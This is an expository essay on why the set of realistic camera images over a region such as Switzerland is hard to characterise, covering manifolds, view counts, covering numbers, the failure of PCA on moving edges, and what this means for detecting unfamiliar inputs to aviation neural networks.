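# Why the set of realistic camera images over a region is hard to characterise, and what this means for detecting unfamiliar inputs

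## What does it mean that the images of a region fill only a tiny part of pixel space?

A digital colour image is a rectangular grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. In the usual format, each number is an integer from 0 to 255. An image 512 pixels wide and 512 pixels high is therefore a list of 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room, these numbers fix a point in a space with 786,432 axes. Pixel space is the space of all such lists, including those that do not look like anything. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) treats the entries as real numbers, which makes the geometry easier. *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces* (2018) keeps to the integers that image files contain, which makes pixel space a finite grid of points. The number of points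 in that grid has about 1.9 million digits.

A camera flown or driven through a region can record only a minute fraction of all possible pixel arrays. That fraction matters to engineers who put neural networks into aircraft, because they need to know whether a network is receiving the kind of images it was built for. This would be simple to check if they had a full description of the images the camera can record, but nobody can write one.

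### Why random pixels do not make photographs

*Recomposed realities* (2025) sets four photographs beside four arrays of uniformly random pixel values, and the two groups are easy to tell apart. A rough calculation shows how unlikely random pixels are to share even one common property of photographs. Pairing each pixel in one colour channel with its right-hand neighbour gives 261,632 pairs. In most photographs, well over half of these pairs differ by no more than 16 of the 256 levels, because skies, fields and walls change slowly from one pixel to the next. Two random pixels have at most a 13 per cent chance of being that close, and the probability that at least half of the pairs are is less than 1 in 10<sup>45,000</sup>. Even an array that passes this test may look nothing like a photograph, since a formless blur also passes.

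The calculation shows that photographs are a tiny share of all arrays, but a set can be this small without having few dimensions. Writers on the subject often conflate the two claims. The arrays that pass the neighbour test, for example, fill a vanishingly small part of pixel space, yet all 786,432 numbers can still vary a little independently, so the region they form has the full number of dimensions. Showing that photographs form a set with few dimensions takes a separate argument and some vocabulary.

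### Manifold, intrinsic dimension and support

A beetle walking along a bent wire in a room has a position in three coordinates, but its distance along the wire from one end is enough to locate it. The wire is a manifold, a set that looks like ordinary flat space in any small enough piece. The surface of the Earth is another example, since it is curved as a whole but looks flat to someone walking on it. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) defines a manifold formally as a set in which every point has a neighbourhood that one can map continuously and reversibly onto flat space of some fixed dimension. That dimension is the set's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent variables needed to describe it locally. It is one for a curve such as the wire and two for a surface, however many coordinates the surrounding space has.

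Now suppose the beetle spends nearly all its time on the warm stretch of wire near a lamp and never visits the far end. A probability distribution describes this habit by assigning a probability to each part of the room. The distribution's support is the region where the probability lies, here the part of the wire the beetle uses. The wire has no volume, so a point chosen at random in the room will practically never fall on it.

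When a camera slides along a straight track past a motionless scene, the image depends on only one number, the camera's position, so the images trace a curve through pixel space. If the camera can also move up and down, the images form a surface. *Computational Analysis of Deformable Manifolds* (2020) makes the same point with a film of a dog walking in a park. Two neighbouring frames lie close together in pixel space, but most arrays at the same distance from the first frame look like noise, so only a few directions lead from one photograph to another.

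This local picture is the better argument that the set of images has few dimensions. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the low-dimensional hypothesis controversial and reports two observations that Goodfellow and colleagues use to argue that it is approximately right. First, small changes of contrast or brightness turn an image into other, very similar images. Second, photographs are rare among random arrays. As the neighbour test shows, this rarity is evidence that the set is small but only weak evidence that it has few dimensions. Researchers have since tried to measure the dimension directly, and their results depend on the data and the method.

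Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein warn that people in machine learning use the word "manifold" loosely, and that the set of images may not be smooth, may not resemble flat space everywhere, and may have different dimensions in different places. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) points out that the manifold hypothesis cannot hold for variables that are independent of each other. Camera sensor noise is close to independent from pixel to pixel, so real images lie, at best, near a manifold and not exactly on it.

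### The statement about Switzerland

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) make this claim about images of Switzerland in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report from a project run by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. In explaining why statistical checks are hard to apply to images, they note that colour images of 512 × 512 pixels span 786,432 dimensions. They write that the images a camera could capture over Switzerland within the concept of operations (the description of what a system is for and how people will use it) "occupy only a small subspace/manifold" of pixel space, and one that is "difficult to characterize".

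They offer this as a remark, without a derivation. The slash also joins two different ideas, a subspace and a manifold. In linear algebra a subspace is flat, so it contains the average of any two of its members. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel produces something like a double exposure, which, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* observes, is not a photograph of anything. So if the Swiss images form either one, it is a curved manifold.

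The remark is about a system that detects other aircraft. Existing collision-avoidance equipment relies on the other aircraft carrying compatible devices, while a camera can also detect a glider or drone that carries none. Cima and colleagues analyse a simplified version with one forward-facing 12-megapixel camera on the nose. Conventional software masks out parts of the aircraft that carries the camera, normalises the colours and cuts each image into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. A neural network examines each tile and returns a box around each aircraft it finds, with a category (fixed-wing, rotorcraft or drone) and a confidence value. Conventional software then links the boxes from successive frames into tracks. The output goes either to a pilot, as advice, or to a fully autonomous flight computer.

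The 786,432 dimensions are those of a single tile, and the full image has about 36 million. Many tiles contain only sky or only ground. In others, the object that matters is tiny. One of the report's illustrations is a 12-megapixel image in which a helicopter takes up a single pixel.

The concept of operations narrows the set considerably. The system is for visual flight in good weather, between one hour after sunrise and one hour before sunset, at least 300 feet above the ground, with pitch of no more than 30 degrees and bank of no more than 60. These limits are easy to state, but it is hard to specify which arrays of pixels they allow, because that depends on every mountain, cloud, roof and aircraft the camera might see. The number of distinct views is very large even for a small country.

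### Why a safety engineer needs the set

Engineers can check conventional avionics software against written requirements, line by line if necessary. Nobody can write such requirements for recognising a helicopter. The developers of a network instead collect images together with the right answers, fit the network to some of them and measure its errors on others. They then argue from the measured errors to the errors that will occur in flight. In words, the guarantee that Cima and colleagues use has this form:

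average error in operation < average error on the design data + ε

The term ε allows for images that the developers never had, and it shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The inequality depends on the assumption that the design data and the images met in operation are all drawn independently from the same probability distribution. When Cima and colleagues write of sampling "uniformly" from the operational space, they mean sampling according to that distribution, not choosing pixel values uniformly at random.

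Suppose a company collects its images over the Swiss lowlands in summer, and pilots then use the system over the Alps in January. The left side of the inequality now refers to one population of images and the right side to another. More summer data would make ε smaller but would not reduce the difference between the two populations. EASA makes the same assumption in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), where it defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data and adds that "unseen" data come from the same distribution as the training data.

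The assumption can also fail in ways that are harder to notice than snow. Cima and colleagues retell an engineering folk tale about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the time of day, presumably because the photographs with tanks and those without were taken at different hours. A dataset for a system meant to work at any hour should contain both tanks and empty scenes at every hour. Checking the presence of tanks against the time of day would have exposed the fault, but someone would first have to think of checking the time of day.

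The frames from a flight are far from independent draws, because frames taken a second apart show almost the same scene. If the network does badly on one frame because the training data included few views of that kind, it will probably do badly on the next few as well. Cima and colleagues discuss these runs of errors in relation to the tracking software, which works best if errors in successive frames are uncorrelated. They also warn that a good average can hide poor performance in some part of the operating space.

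### Operating conditions and unfamiliar inputs

Engineers usually describe the intended conditions with an operational design domain (ODD). EASA defines it as the operating conditions under which a learned component is specifically designed to function as intended, and asks for a set of parameters with their ranges, distribution and dependencies. For the whole system, EASA uses a less detailed description called the "operational domain". Engineers use the ODD to guide how they choose training data and check data in operation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define an ODD.

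To fill that gap, the German paper (2026) proposes a standard set of tables for recording the conditions. The rules are still being prepared. EASA (2026) lists a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI from November 2025 and a proposed third issue of the concept paper from June 2026. It continues to ask for evidence that a system performs safely within its declared operational domain.

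An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the distribution on which the developers trained and tested the system. EASA distinguishes OOD inputs from outliers, which lie outside the range of at least one ODD parameter, and from novelties, which lie inside all the listed ranges but would have fallen outside if the list had been complete. Suppose an ODD limits altitude and the position of the sun but omits the state of the lens. An image taken at 200 feet, below the minimum altitude, is an outlier, and an altimeter can detect it. An image taken at 5,000 feet through a lens smeared with dead insects is a novelty. It satisfies every listed condition, but the training data may contain nothing like it.

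Strictly speaking, "out of distribution" describes where an image came from, which nobody can determine with certainty from its pixels. Two distributions might produce the same image, one often and the other rarely. Cima and colleagues therefore treat detection as statistical testing, which provides evidence for or against a hypothesis rather than a definite answer.

### Possible, likely and recorded images

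"The set" of images over Switzerland can mean all the images that the camera could physically record within the stated conditions, the images it is likely to record, or the images that the developers actually have. In the beetle example, these correspond to the whole wire, the warm stretch near the lamp, and the few positions that an observer has noted down.

Definitions of a "natural image" have the same ambiguity. According to *Recomposed realities*, some researchers mean any photograph of any scene taken with a regular camera, which is a criterion of possibility. Others mean images with the statistical structure to which human vision has adapted, which is closer to a criterion of likelihood. Both classes are much wider than an aircraft needs. A photograph of a kitchen is a natural image but is not in the Swiss set, so a detector that can only tell photographs from noise would be of little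 use in the cockpit.

A dozen hot-air balloons could rise together out of an alpine valley on a clear morning, but the sight is improbable and quite likely absent from the training data. If it appears in one frame out of ten million, the network could fail every time and its overall failure rate would rise by only one in ten million. The guarantee on the average failure rate would still hold, but it would not protect a pilot approaching the balloons. Collecting more data helps only slowly with such cases. A million training images are still isolated points in pixel space, and any claim about what lies between them depends on an assumption about the shape of the set of realistic images.

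It also matters which of the three a monitor is meant to track. A monitor that rejects every image unlike the training data would reject the balloons. It should do so if its purpose is to detect when the network is handling images its training data doesn't support, but not if its purpose is to keep the system running wherever its designers intended it to work.

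## How many different images can be taken over one region?

The image that a camera records depends on where the camera is and how it points, on its settings, on the light and the weather, and on what happens to be on the ground at that moment. The imaging map expresses this dependence as a function:

image = R(camera pose, camera settings, light, weather, scene state) + sensor noise

"Pose" means position and orientation. The image set of a region is every image that R can produce from the input values that the region and operating conditions allow. Its size depends on how many inputs there are and how small a change in each one is enough to change the image.

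*Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) writes the same function as I = h(g, ξ, ν) + n. Here g is the viewpoint, ξ is the scene (the shapes of its surfaces and how much light each point on them reflects), ν covers cast shadows, obstructions and similar influences, and n is noise. In the simplest version, a pixel's value is the brightness at the point where a straight line from the camera through that pixel first meets a surface, with the contrast adjusted and noise added.

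If the world is simple enough, one can write down the whole function. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, did this for an aircraft approaching a runway. Their scene contains only the left and right edges of the runway, each a line segment, and each pixel is either on or off. Four numbers give the aircraft's pitch, its altitude, and its position across and along the runway. To find where a point on a line appears in the image, they shift and rotate it into the camera's coordinates, divide by its distance in front of the camera, scale by the focal length and round to a whole pixel. They could then use the function in a formal proof about the neural network that steers the aircraft. But the scene has no grass, tyre marks or shadows. They describe the general lack of such models of the camera image as a central obstacle to verifying vision-based systems.

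### A frozen scene

Suppose the camera's settings are fixed and time stops over the region, so the sun, cars and leaves stay where they are. Apart from sensor noise, the image then depends only on the camera's pose, which has three parameters for position and three for orientation (heading, pitch and roll). The possible images therefore form a set of at most six dimensions, however many pixels each one has.

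The number of dimensions can be lower than six because different poses sometimes produce the same image. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk, 2011) gives the example of a uniformly coloured sphere turning about a fixed axis. Every angle gives the same picture, so the set of images is a single point. Similarly, a drone moving over a featureless snowfield would take nearly the same image from many different poses.

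*Light Field Super-Resolution* (2025) describes the plenoptic function, which gives the brightness of the light at every point in space (three variables), in every direction (two), at every wavelength (one) and at every moment (one). Freezing the scene and considering a single colour leaves five of these seven variables. Every photograph of the frozen scene records part of this function, namely the light that arrives at one point from a range of directions. Specifying that part takes six numbers rather than five, because rolling the camera about its line of sight also changes which pixel receives which ray.

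### Counting the views

To estimate how many different images the six dimensions of camera pose allow, suppose a drone flies about 100 metres above a flat area of 10 by 10 kilometres. Its downward camera has a 60-degree field of view and 512 pixels across the image. The image spans 2 × 100 × tan 30°, or about 115 metres of ground, so one pixel covers about 0.23 metres. We then vary each pose parameter in steps just large enough to move some part of the image by about one pixel.

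| Pose parameter | Range | Size of one step | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| East–west position | 10 km | 0.2255 m | 44,300 |
| North–south position | 10 km | 0.2255 m | 44,300 |
| Height | 50 to 150 m | 0.39% of the height | 280 |
| Heading | 360° | 0.22° | 1,600 |
| Pitch | 30° | 0.12° | 256 |
| Roll | 30° | 0.12° | 256 |

Each step in height or heading moves the edge of the picture, 256 pixels from the centre, by one pixel. Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives roughly 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> views. A video showing each view once, at 30 frames a second, would last about 60 billion years.

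This count is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Over flat ground, some poses give almost the same image. If the drone tilts by one step and moves 0.23 metres to compensate, the image changes by only about a third of a pixel at the edge. Merging such near-duplicates could reduce the count by a factor of about ten. But a pixel covers less ground when the drone flies lower, which makes the position steps smaller and raises the count somewhat.

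Pixel space contains 256<sup>786,432</sup> arrays of this size, or about 10<sup>1,893,917</sup>. Only about 10<sup>20</sup> of these are views of the region, which is a minute share but still far too many to record or list.

Real datasets sample pose very thinly. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026) presents a collection of synthetic images for training networks to find runways. The files used to generate the images list much the same inputs as R takes: an image size of 1024 × 1024 pixels, a 60-degree field of view, six numbers for the pose, and a date and time. *LARD 2.0* divides the approach to each runway into three segments and draws ten random poses in each, which gives 30 images per runway from each of five image sources. About 110,000 images remained after faulty ones were removed. A grid with only two values for each of the six pose parameters would need 64 images per runway.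 Thirty may still be enough to train a useful network, since networks can interpolate and runways resemble each other, but the network's performance would then depend mostly on its ability to interpolate.

### How the number of samples grows with dimension

The count depends on the choice of a one-pixel step. Halving the step for all six parameters would multiply the count by 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, and using a tenth of a pixel would multiply it by 10<sup>6</sup>, or a million. The exponent is the number of dimensions, as it is for manifolds in general.

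Mathematicians express it with the covering number, which *Adversarial Manifold Estimation* (2020) defines as the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together cover a set. For an image set, this is the smallest number of reference images such that every plausible image lies within a distance ε of at least one of them. *Denoising diffusion probabilistic models are optimally adaptive to unknown low dimensionality* (2024) uses the following bound for a compact manifold M of dimension k:

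N(ε) ≤ (vol(M) / ω<sub>k</sub>) × (π/2)<sup>k</sup> × (1/ε)<sup>k</sup>

Here vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold (length for a curve, area for a surface), and ω<sub>k</sub> is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in k dimensions. The bound holds when ε is small compared with the radius of the manifold's tightest bends. The sharp edges in photographs make this condition hard to meet.

The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) makes the same point about learning from data, where the number of cells needed to cover the data at a given resolution depends on the intrinsic dimension and not on the number of coordinates. Low-dimensional structure is an attractive idea because a learner facing 786,432 truly independent numbers could not cover the possibilities.

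But the number of possible images still grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. With ten distinguishable values per parameter, six parameters give a million combinations, 20 give 10<sup>20</sup>, and 100 give 10<sup>100</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Random sampling does not avoid this. *A study of the classification of low-dimensional data with supervised manifold learning* (2015) shows that if the two most distant points of a set of dimension D are a distance Θ apart, a ball of small radius δ around one of its points holds a share of roughly (δ/Θ)<sup>D</sup> of the set. A random sample lands in the ball with that probability, so the number of samples needed also grows exponentially with D.

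The same paper adds that this growth is often tolerable because the data usually have a low intrinsic dimension, but that is less reassuring for a camera over a region. Ten values per pose parameter would cover the frozen area in a million images, with neighbouring camera positions about a kilometre apart. Each image is only 115 metres wide, so most of the ground would not appear in any level view. A changing scene would be even harder to cover.

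### Letting the scene change

Letting time vary adds more parameters, some of which affect the whole image at once. Describing the sun's position takes two angles, haze takes at least one number, and cloud takes many more. If a parameter has ten distinguishable values, adding it multiplies the number of possible images by ten.

Software can remove only some of this variation. Cima and colleagues point out that software can brighten a very dark image to a standard level, but the result may contain less information than an image taken at that level, or different information.

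Seasons change nearly all of a natural scene's appearance without changing its layout. *VISTA* (2025) uses images from six 3.5-kilometre drone flights, spread over a year, above the same dense forest in Finland's Båtvik area. The images changed drastically between flights because the foliage, snow cover, lighting and sharpness of the shadows all changed.

Other parameters are local, such as whether a car is in its parking space, a shutter is open, or a patch of snow has melted. A thousand independent parameters with two states each have 2<sup>1,000</sup> combinations, so they multiply the number of possible images by about 10<sup>301</sup>.

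The full factor applies to a single view only if all thousand details are visible in it. In the example, that is one detail per patch of ground about 3.7 metres across, or 16 by 16 pixels. A village during a thaw might have nearly that much detail, but open pasture would not. The details are also not really independent, since snow on one roof usually means snow on the next. If a thousand details vary only as much as a hundred independent ones would, the factor falls to about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is still larger than the number of camera views.

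Objects that come between the camera and the ground add more variety. *Visual Scene Representations* (Soatto, Dong and Karianakis, 2014) notes that handling every possible obstruction would mean considering every subset of the pixels, which it calls "clearly intractable even for very small images". An image of 8 × 8 pixels has 2<sup>64</sup> subsets, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Most of these do not match the outline of any real bird, branch or aircraft, so the figure is only an upper limit. But separating the realistic outlines from the rest would require describing everything that might pass in front of the camera.

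This variety hardly affects the comparison with pixel space. Even after including the full factor of 10<sup>301</sup>, the images make up less than one part in 10<sup>1,890,000</sup> of the possible pixel arrays.

### Why the list of scene variables has no natural end

A scene cannot be described by a finite list of variables, so we cannot calculate the total number of images by listing the variables and multiplying. The shape of a surface and its reflectance have a value at every point, and there are infinitely many points. Soatto and colleagues therefore treat the scene as an infinite-dimensional parameter, and *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* concludes that the space of scenes has no "natural" or "sufficient" division into finitely many pieces.

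A camera has limited resolution, so one could ignore details much smaller than a pixel, which makes the problem finite. An image set cannot have more dimensions than pixel space, and many different scenes produce the same image. For example, *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* shows a flat painting on a road that, from the right position, looks like a girl picking up a ball.

A finite list can still be far too long. At the lowest height in the example, 50 metres, a pixel covers about 11 centimetres of ground. The whole area contains nearly 8 billion patches of that size, each with its own colour. Nearly all combinations of those colours would look like noise, so one would need to know which combinations make plausible ground, which is the original problem applied to the ground instead of the image.

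Engineers who try to list the relevant factors in practice find that the list keeps growing. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) collected factors they had found relevant in testing self-driving cars. Their list includes funeral processions, street festivals, water-filled potholes, wind-blown objects and insects smashed on a sensor, and they call it "almost certainly incomplete". They also warn that engineers must consider combinations of these factors, and that some vehicle in a large fleet will frequently encounter something unlikely.

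Their list is for roads, but aviation has the same difficulty. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, write that the list of conditions for a vision-based landing system "could be infinite depending on the level of details". They first describe the operational design domain at the level of images as the infinite set of all images an aircraft could see while landing on a very large set of runways. They call this description "unexploitable", since nobody can check a dataset against it.

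They can specify the geometry precisely, with ranges for six pose parameters, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point and a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats these six ranges as the operational design domain for its case study. Bougacha and colleagues keep the weather at its best throughout, partly because some of their image sources cannot produce night scenes or bad weather. These are sensible ways to make a project feasible, but they fix or leave out most of the inputs to R and keep those that were easy to express as numbers. Cima and colleagues similarly write that in aircraft detection one may know the distribution of altitudes or object sizes, but it would be "impossible to parameterize most image aspects".

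### The region keeps changing

The plenoptic function has only one variable for time because the region passes through only one sequence of states. If a camera's settings are fixed, six pose parameters and the time determine each noise-free image it could record over the region next year. The set of those images therefore has at most seven dimensions, though this bound applies only to the states that the region actually passes through that year.

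The people building the system beforehand don't know which sequence of states will occur, so they have to prepare for every sequence that might. Their data come from the part of the sequence that has already happened.

*OrthoLoC* (2025), a dataset for working out a drone's position from maps and aerial images, addresses the gap between reference data and current conditions. The reference data for a flight may be months or years old. Since it was collected, season or lighting may have changed the area's appearance, and building work or vegetation growth may have changed its structure. These changes vary unpredictably from place to place.

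Gao, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation*, tested how well a drone can navigate with an old map. They gathered aerial images of 100 squares of Switzerland, each one kilometre across, which together cover the same area as the example above. Each square had two to four images, typically taken about three years apart, for 257 in total. In simulation, a drone started at an unknown position and had to reach a known goal by comparing its camera view with an image from a different year. Using their method, which tracks many possible positions and drops those that fit the views poorly, the drone reached the goal in 91 per cent of trials. With a more conventional method that relies on a single estimate of its position, it reached the goal in 51 per cent.

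The success rates fell to 60 per cent and 8 per cent when the test was repeated with satellite images from before and after natural disasters. Some of the drop may come from the second set's different kind of imagery and smaller camera views. The tests were also easier than real flight because the views were cut from survey images, so the simulated camera never tilted or changed height, and only two of the six pose parameters varied.

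Even so, the results suggest that an old map remains quite useful after a few years of ordinary change, while the destruction of landmarks does much more harm. Gao and colleagues also explain mathematically why a better route cannot always make up for an outdated map. A view helps the drone locate itself only if it matches the old map better at the drone's true position than at the wrong ones. If no view the drone can reach meets this condition, no detour will help, because the map lacks the necessary information. Training sets have the same limit, since photographs taken before a flood, however many, will not show the valley after it.

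## Why do ordinary geometric tools fail on sets of images?

Mathematicians have three usual ways to describe the circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. The equation x² + y² = 1 is a membership test, because a point lies on the circle exactly when it satisfies the equation. The formula (cos t, sin t) is a parametrisation, because it produces every point of the circle as t runs from 0 to 360 degrees. The third way is to lay short straight segments along the circle, each closely approximating the part it touches. To describe the image set of a region, a mathematician would likewise look for a membership test, a parametrisation or a collection of small flat patches.

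A membership test would determine whether some camera pose and some state of the scene could have produced a given array of pixels. A direct test would have to search all poses and states and allow for anything that might block part of the view, which Soatto and colleagues showed to be intractable. When they match images of the same scene, they compare small patches of fixed shape and vary only the size. Leaving out some visible pixels weakens this comparison but doesn't invalidate it. However, comparing patches would be an incomplete membership test, because every patch of an array can look plausible even when the whole image is impossible, such as one where a lake continues halfway up a cliff.

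*Blind Image Restoration via Merging the Manifold Hypothesis, Kernel Method* (2025) writes a parametrisation as a list of functions, one for each pixel, that all depend on the same few parameters. The imaging map R has this form but requires a full description of the scene. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, can learn an approximate substitute from examples. A parametrisation also only maps parameters to images. Finding the parameters that produce a given image, or showing that none exist, is again the membership problem.

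Many standard methods of data analysis fit flat patches to a collection of photographs, which has the advantage of requiring no knowledge of the scene. These methods work less well on images mainly because objects have edges that move from one image to another.

### Moving objects and principal component analysis

The simplest approach approximates the whole set with a single flat patch. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the best-fitting patch. It starts from the average image and finds the pattern that, added in varying amounts, accounts for as much of the variation between images as possible. It then finds a second pattern, perpendicular to the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. After n patterns, each image is approximately described by n numbers, which give the amount of each pattern to add.

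Adding or averaging images pixel by pixel works well when the images differ by blending. For example, a photograph of a room lit by two lamps looks like the sum of the photographs taken with each lamp alone, provided that pixel values are proportional to the light. It works badly when objects move, because the average of photographs taken before and after the movement is a double exposure.

Hesthaven, Peherstorfer and Unger (2026), in *Nonlinear model reduction for transport-dominated problems*, compared two simulations on a line of 1,024 points. In the first, heat spread along the line, and 20 patterns reproduced all the recorded states to the computer's numerical precision. In the second, a narrow bump slid along the line without changing shape, and at least 150 patterns were necessary. The bump needed this many even though its states depend only on its position, because a pattern that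 helps to draw the bump in one place is of little use elsewhere.

The problem is worse for sharp edges. Suppose a strip is white to the left of an edge and black to the right, and the edge slides from one end to the other in N equal steps. Each step changes a thin bar of the strip. The N bars do not overlap, so the changes are perpendicular directions in pixel space, and a flat subspace with fewer than N dimensions cannot contain them all. Ohlberger and Rave (2015), in *Reduced Basis Methods*, conclude from this argument that any method relying on one linear subspace is "bound to fail" here.

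Ettinger, Sarig and Yomdin, in *Linear versus Non-linear Acquisition of Step-Functions*, calculate how large the error must be. If the distance between an all-black and an all-white strip is 1, the best subspace of n dimensions leaves a worst-case error of

1/(4√n) ≤ error ≤ 2/(π√(n − 1))

An error of 0.05 therefore requires at least 25 dimensions, and halving it requires about four times as many. Other patterns would hardly do better, since sine waves already achieve the upper bound. But a single number, the position of the edge, describes each strip exactly.

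A set of aerial photographs can need several hundred principal components without several hundred things varying independently, because the number of components depends partly on how far objects move across the picture.

Ettinger and colleagues also let each strip use its own small selection from a large stock of patterns. The error then falls exponentially with the number of patterns used. But the selection changes as the edge moves, so representing all the edge's positions still requires the entire stock. This suggests using many small flat patches instead of one large one, which works if the set looks flat close up.

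### The square-root law

On a smooth curve, small movements behave as they do on a straight line, so moving twice as far gives twice the distance. Moving edges don't behave this way. Suppose a vertical edge separates a dark forest from a bright field in a single-colour tile 512 pixels high, and the two sides differ by 100 brightness levels. If the edge moves sideways by d pixels, 512 × d pixels change by 100 levels each. The sum of the squared differences is 512 × d × 100², and the Euclidean distance between the two images is its square root:

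distance = 100 × √(512 × d)

A movement of one pixel gives a distance of about 2,263, and a movement four times as large only doubles it, to about 4,525. Dividing the distance by d gives the average rate of change, 100 × √512 / √d, which grows without limit as d shrinks. A derivative is the limit of this rate, so a perfectly sharp edge has no derivative. If the brightness instead changed gradually across the tile, every pixel would change in proportion to d, and so would the distance.

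The square root follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Each small movement of the edge changes a different bar of pixels, so each step is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Four steps of equal length, each perpendicular to all the others, end only two step lengths from the start. This requires four dimensions, and pixel space has more than enough. Ettinger and colleagues call such a curve a "crinkled arc". They recount a theorem that all crinkled arcs have the same shape, differing only in size, position, orientation and the speed of travel along them. A growing disk traces the same curve as a sliding edge. For outlines that move in more complicated ways, Ettinger and colleagues show that smaller steps are typically closer to perpendicular.

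Probability theorists call the curve the Wiener spiral. *Regularity of Gaussian processes, metric entropy and the Wills functional* (Dospolova, Germanskov and Zaporozhets, 2026) describes the spiral's connection with Brownian motion, the random jitter of a particle in water, whose typical displacement also grows as the square root of time.

In *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space* (2005), Donoho and Grimes derived the distance between images of a black disk at different positions on a white background. For a small shift, the area covered by one disk but not the other is proportional to the shift, and the distance between the images is the square root of that area. If the disk travels a fixed distance in n steps, the image distance for each step is proportional to 1/√n, so the length of the whole path is proportional to √n. Measuring with steps a hundred times finer makes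 the path ten times longer, and in the limit every path has infinite length. They call such a family of images an articulation manifold, and it is continuous but not differentiable.

The law also changes how many reference images it takes to cover the set. In the strip example, a ball of radius r centred on one image contains only the images whose edges lie within r² of that image's edge. Covering the whole slide takes about 1/(2r²) balls, which is 50 for a radius of 0.1 and 200 for a radius of 0.05. A straight line of length 1 would take 5 and 10 balls at the same radii. Halving the radius quadruples the number of balls, as it does for a surface, although only one parameter varies. *Random Walks in the High-Dimensional Limit II* (2023) states that the curve's Hausdorff dimension, a measure of dimension based on coverings, is 2.

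The same rule doubles the exponent for larger families. If all six pose parameters move edges, the number of balls grows as 1/r<sup>12</sup> instead of 1/r<sup>6</sup>. The covering bound for smooth manifolds therefore does not hold for perfectly sharp images, and a method that estimates dimension from distances between neighbours may count one parameter as two.

### What pixels and lenses change

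In *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005) tested how flat patches fitted to a set of images change with scale. The images showed a disk that could move in two directions, so each patch was a plane. They used PCA to fit one plane to the images with the disk within 1/4 of a given position and another to those with it within 1/8. On a smooth surface the two planes would be nearly parallel at small scales, but here the angle between them was about 30 degrees.

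They also derived a formula for a similar procedure that blurs the images first. When the blur is already small and shrinks further by a factor α, the plane turns by an angle given by

cos(angle) = √(2α / (1 + α²))

Halving the blur (α = 1/2) turns the plane by 26.6 degrees, close to the measured 26.4 degrees. Halving it four times turns the plane by 69 degrees in total. The plane does not converge as the blur shrinks, because each finer scale adds new directions.

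The finest scale in a real photograph is the pixel. When an edge moves by less than a pixel, the brightness of one column of pixels changes in proportion to the movement. In the forest example, a movement of d pixels gives a distance of 100 × √512 × d, which doubles when d doubles. The distance starts to grow as the square root of d at about one pixel of movement, or somewhat later if the lens blurs the edge over several pixels. Wakin and colleagues note that the twisting continues down to the finest scale in the image, but that the pixels must eventually stop it.

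So flat patches do exist for real images, but they are small. If each patch covers about one pixel of movement in each pose parameter, describing the frozen area in the earlier example would take about as many patches as there are views, or roughly 6 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

Mathematical work on image generators usually assumes a smoother set. *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* (2026) assumes an infinitely smooth manifold with no boundary and a positive reach, which means that every point within some fixed distance of the manifold has a single nearest point on it. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) makes a similar assumption about small patches of images, and calls their low dimension "an empirical and conjectural premise".

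Pixels and lens blur make it more reasonable to assume the image set is smooth than it would be if edges were perfectly sharp. But a set that bends noticeably when the image moves by a pixel or less has a small reach, and the constants in the theorems depend on the reach. An operating limit, such as a maximum altitude, also gives the set a boundary.

### When distance carries no information

The square-root law applies to small movements. For larger ones, the distance between images can stop depending on how far something moves. Nagaraj and colleagues point out that once two disks of the same size no longer overlap, the distance between their images stays the same however far apart the disks are.

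Suppose a dark aircraft 10 pixels across appears in a tile of clear sky. Moving the aircraft 11 pixels to the right gives an image just as far from the original as moving it 400 pixels. An image of empty sky is closer than either, because it differs from the original only where the original shows the aircraft, while the shifted images also differ where their own aircraft appears. So the nearest neighbour of an aircraft photograph may well be a photograph with no aircraft, unless the collection includes one in which the aircraft covers more than half of the same pixels.

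This matters for manifold learning, which tries to recover the hidden parameters from the images. Isomap, one such method, links each image to its nearest neighbours and measures longer distances by adding up the lengths of the links along the shortest route. Nagaraj and colleagues warn that such methods are "doomed to fail" without dense sampling. For the 10-pixel aircraft, a square grid of positions with overlap between neighbours needs more than 2,500 images for just one outline at one size. Each further parameter multiplies the number of images needed, and *Representation Learning via Manifold Flattening and Reconstruction* (2023) considers this growth infeasible even when the intrinsic dimension is fairly low.

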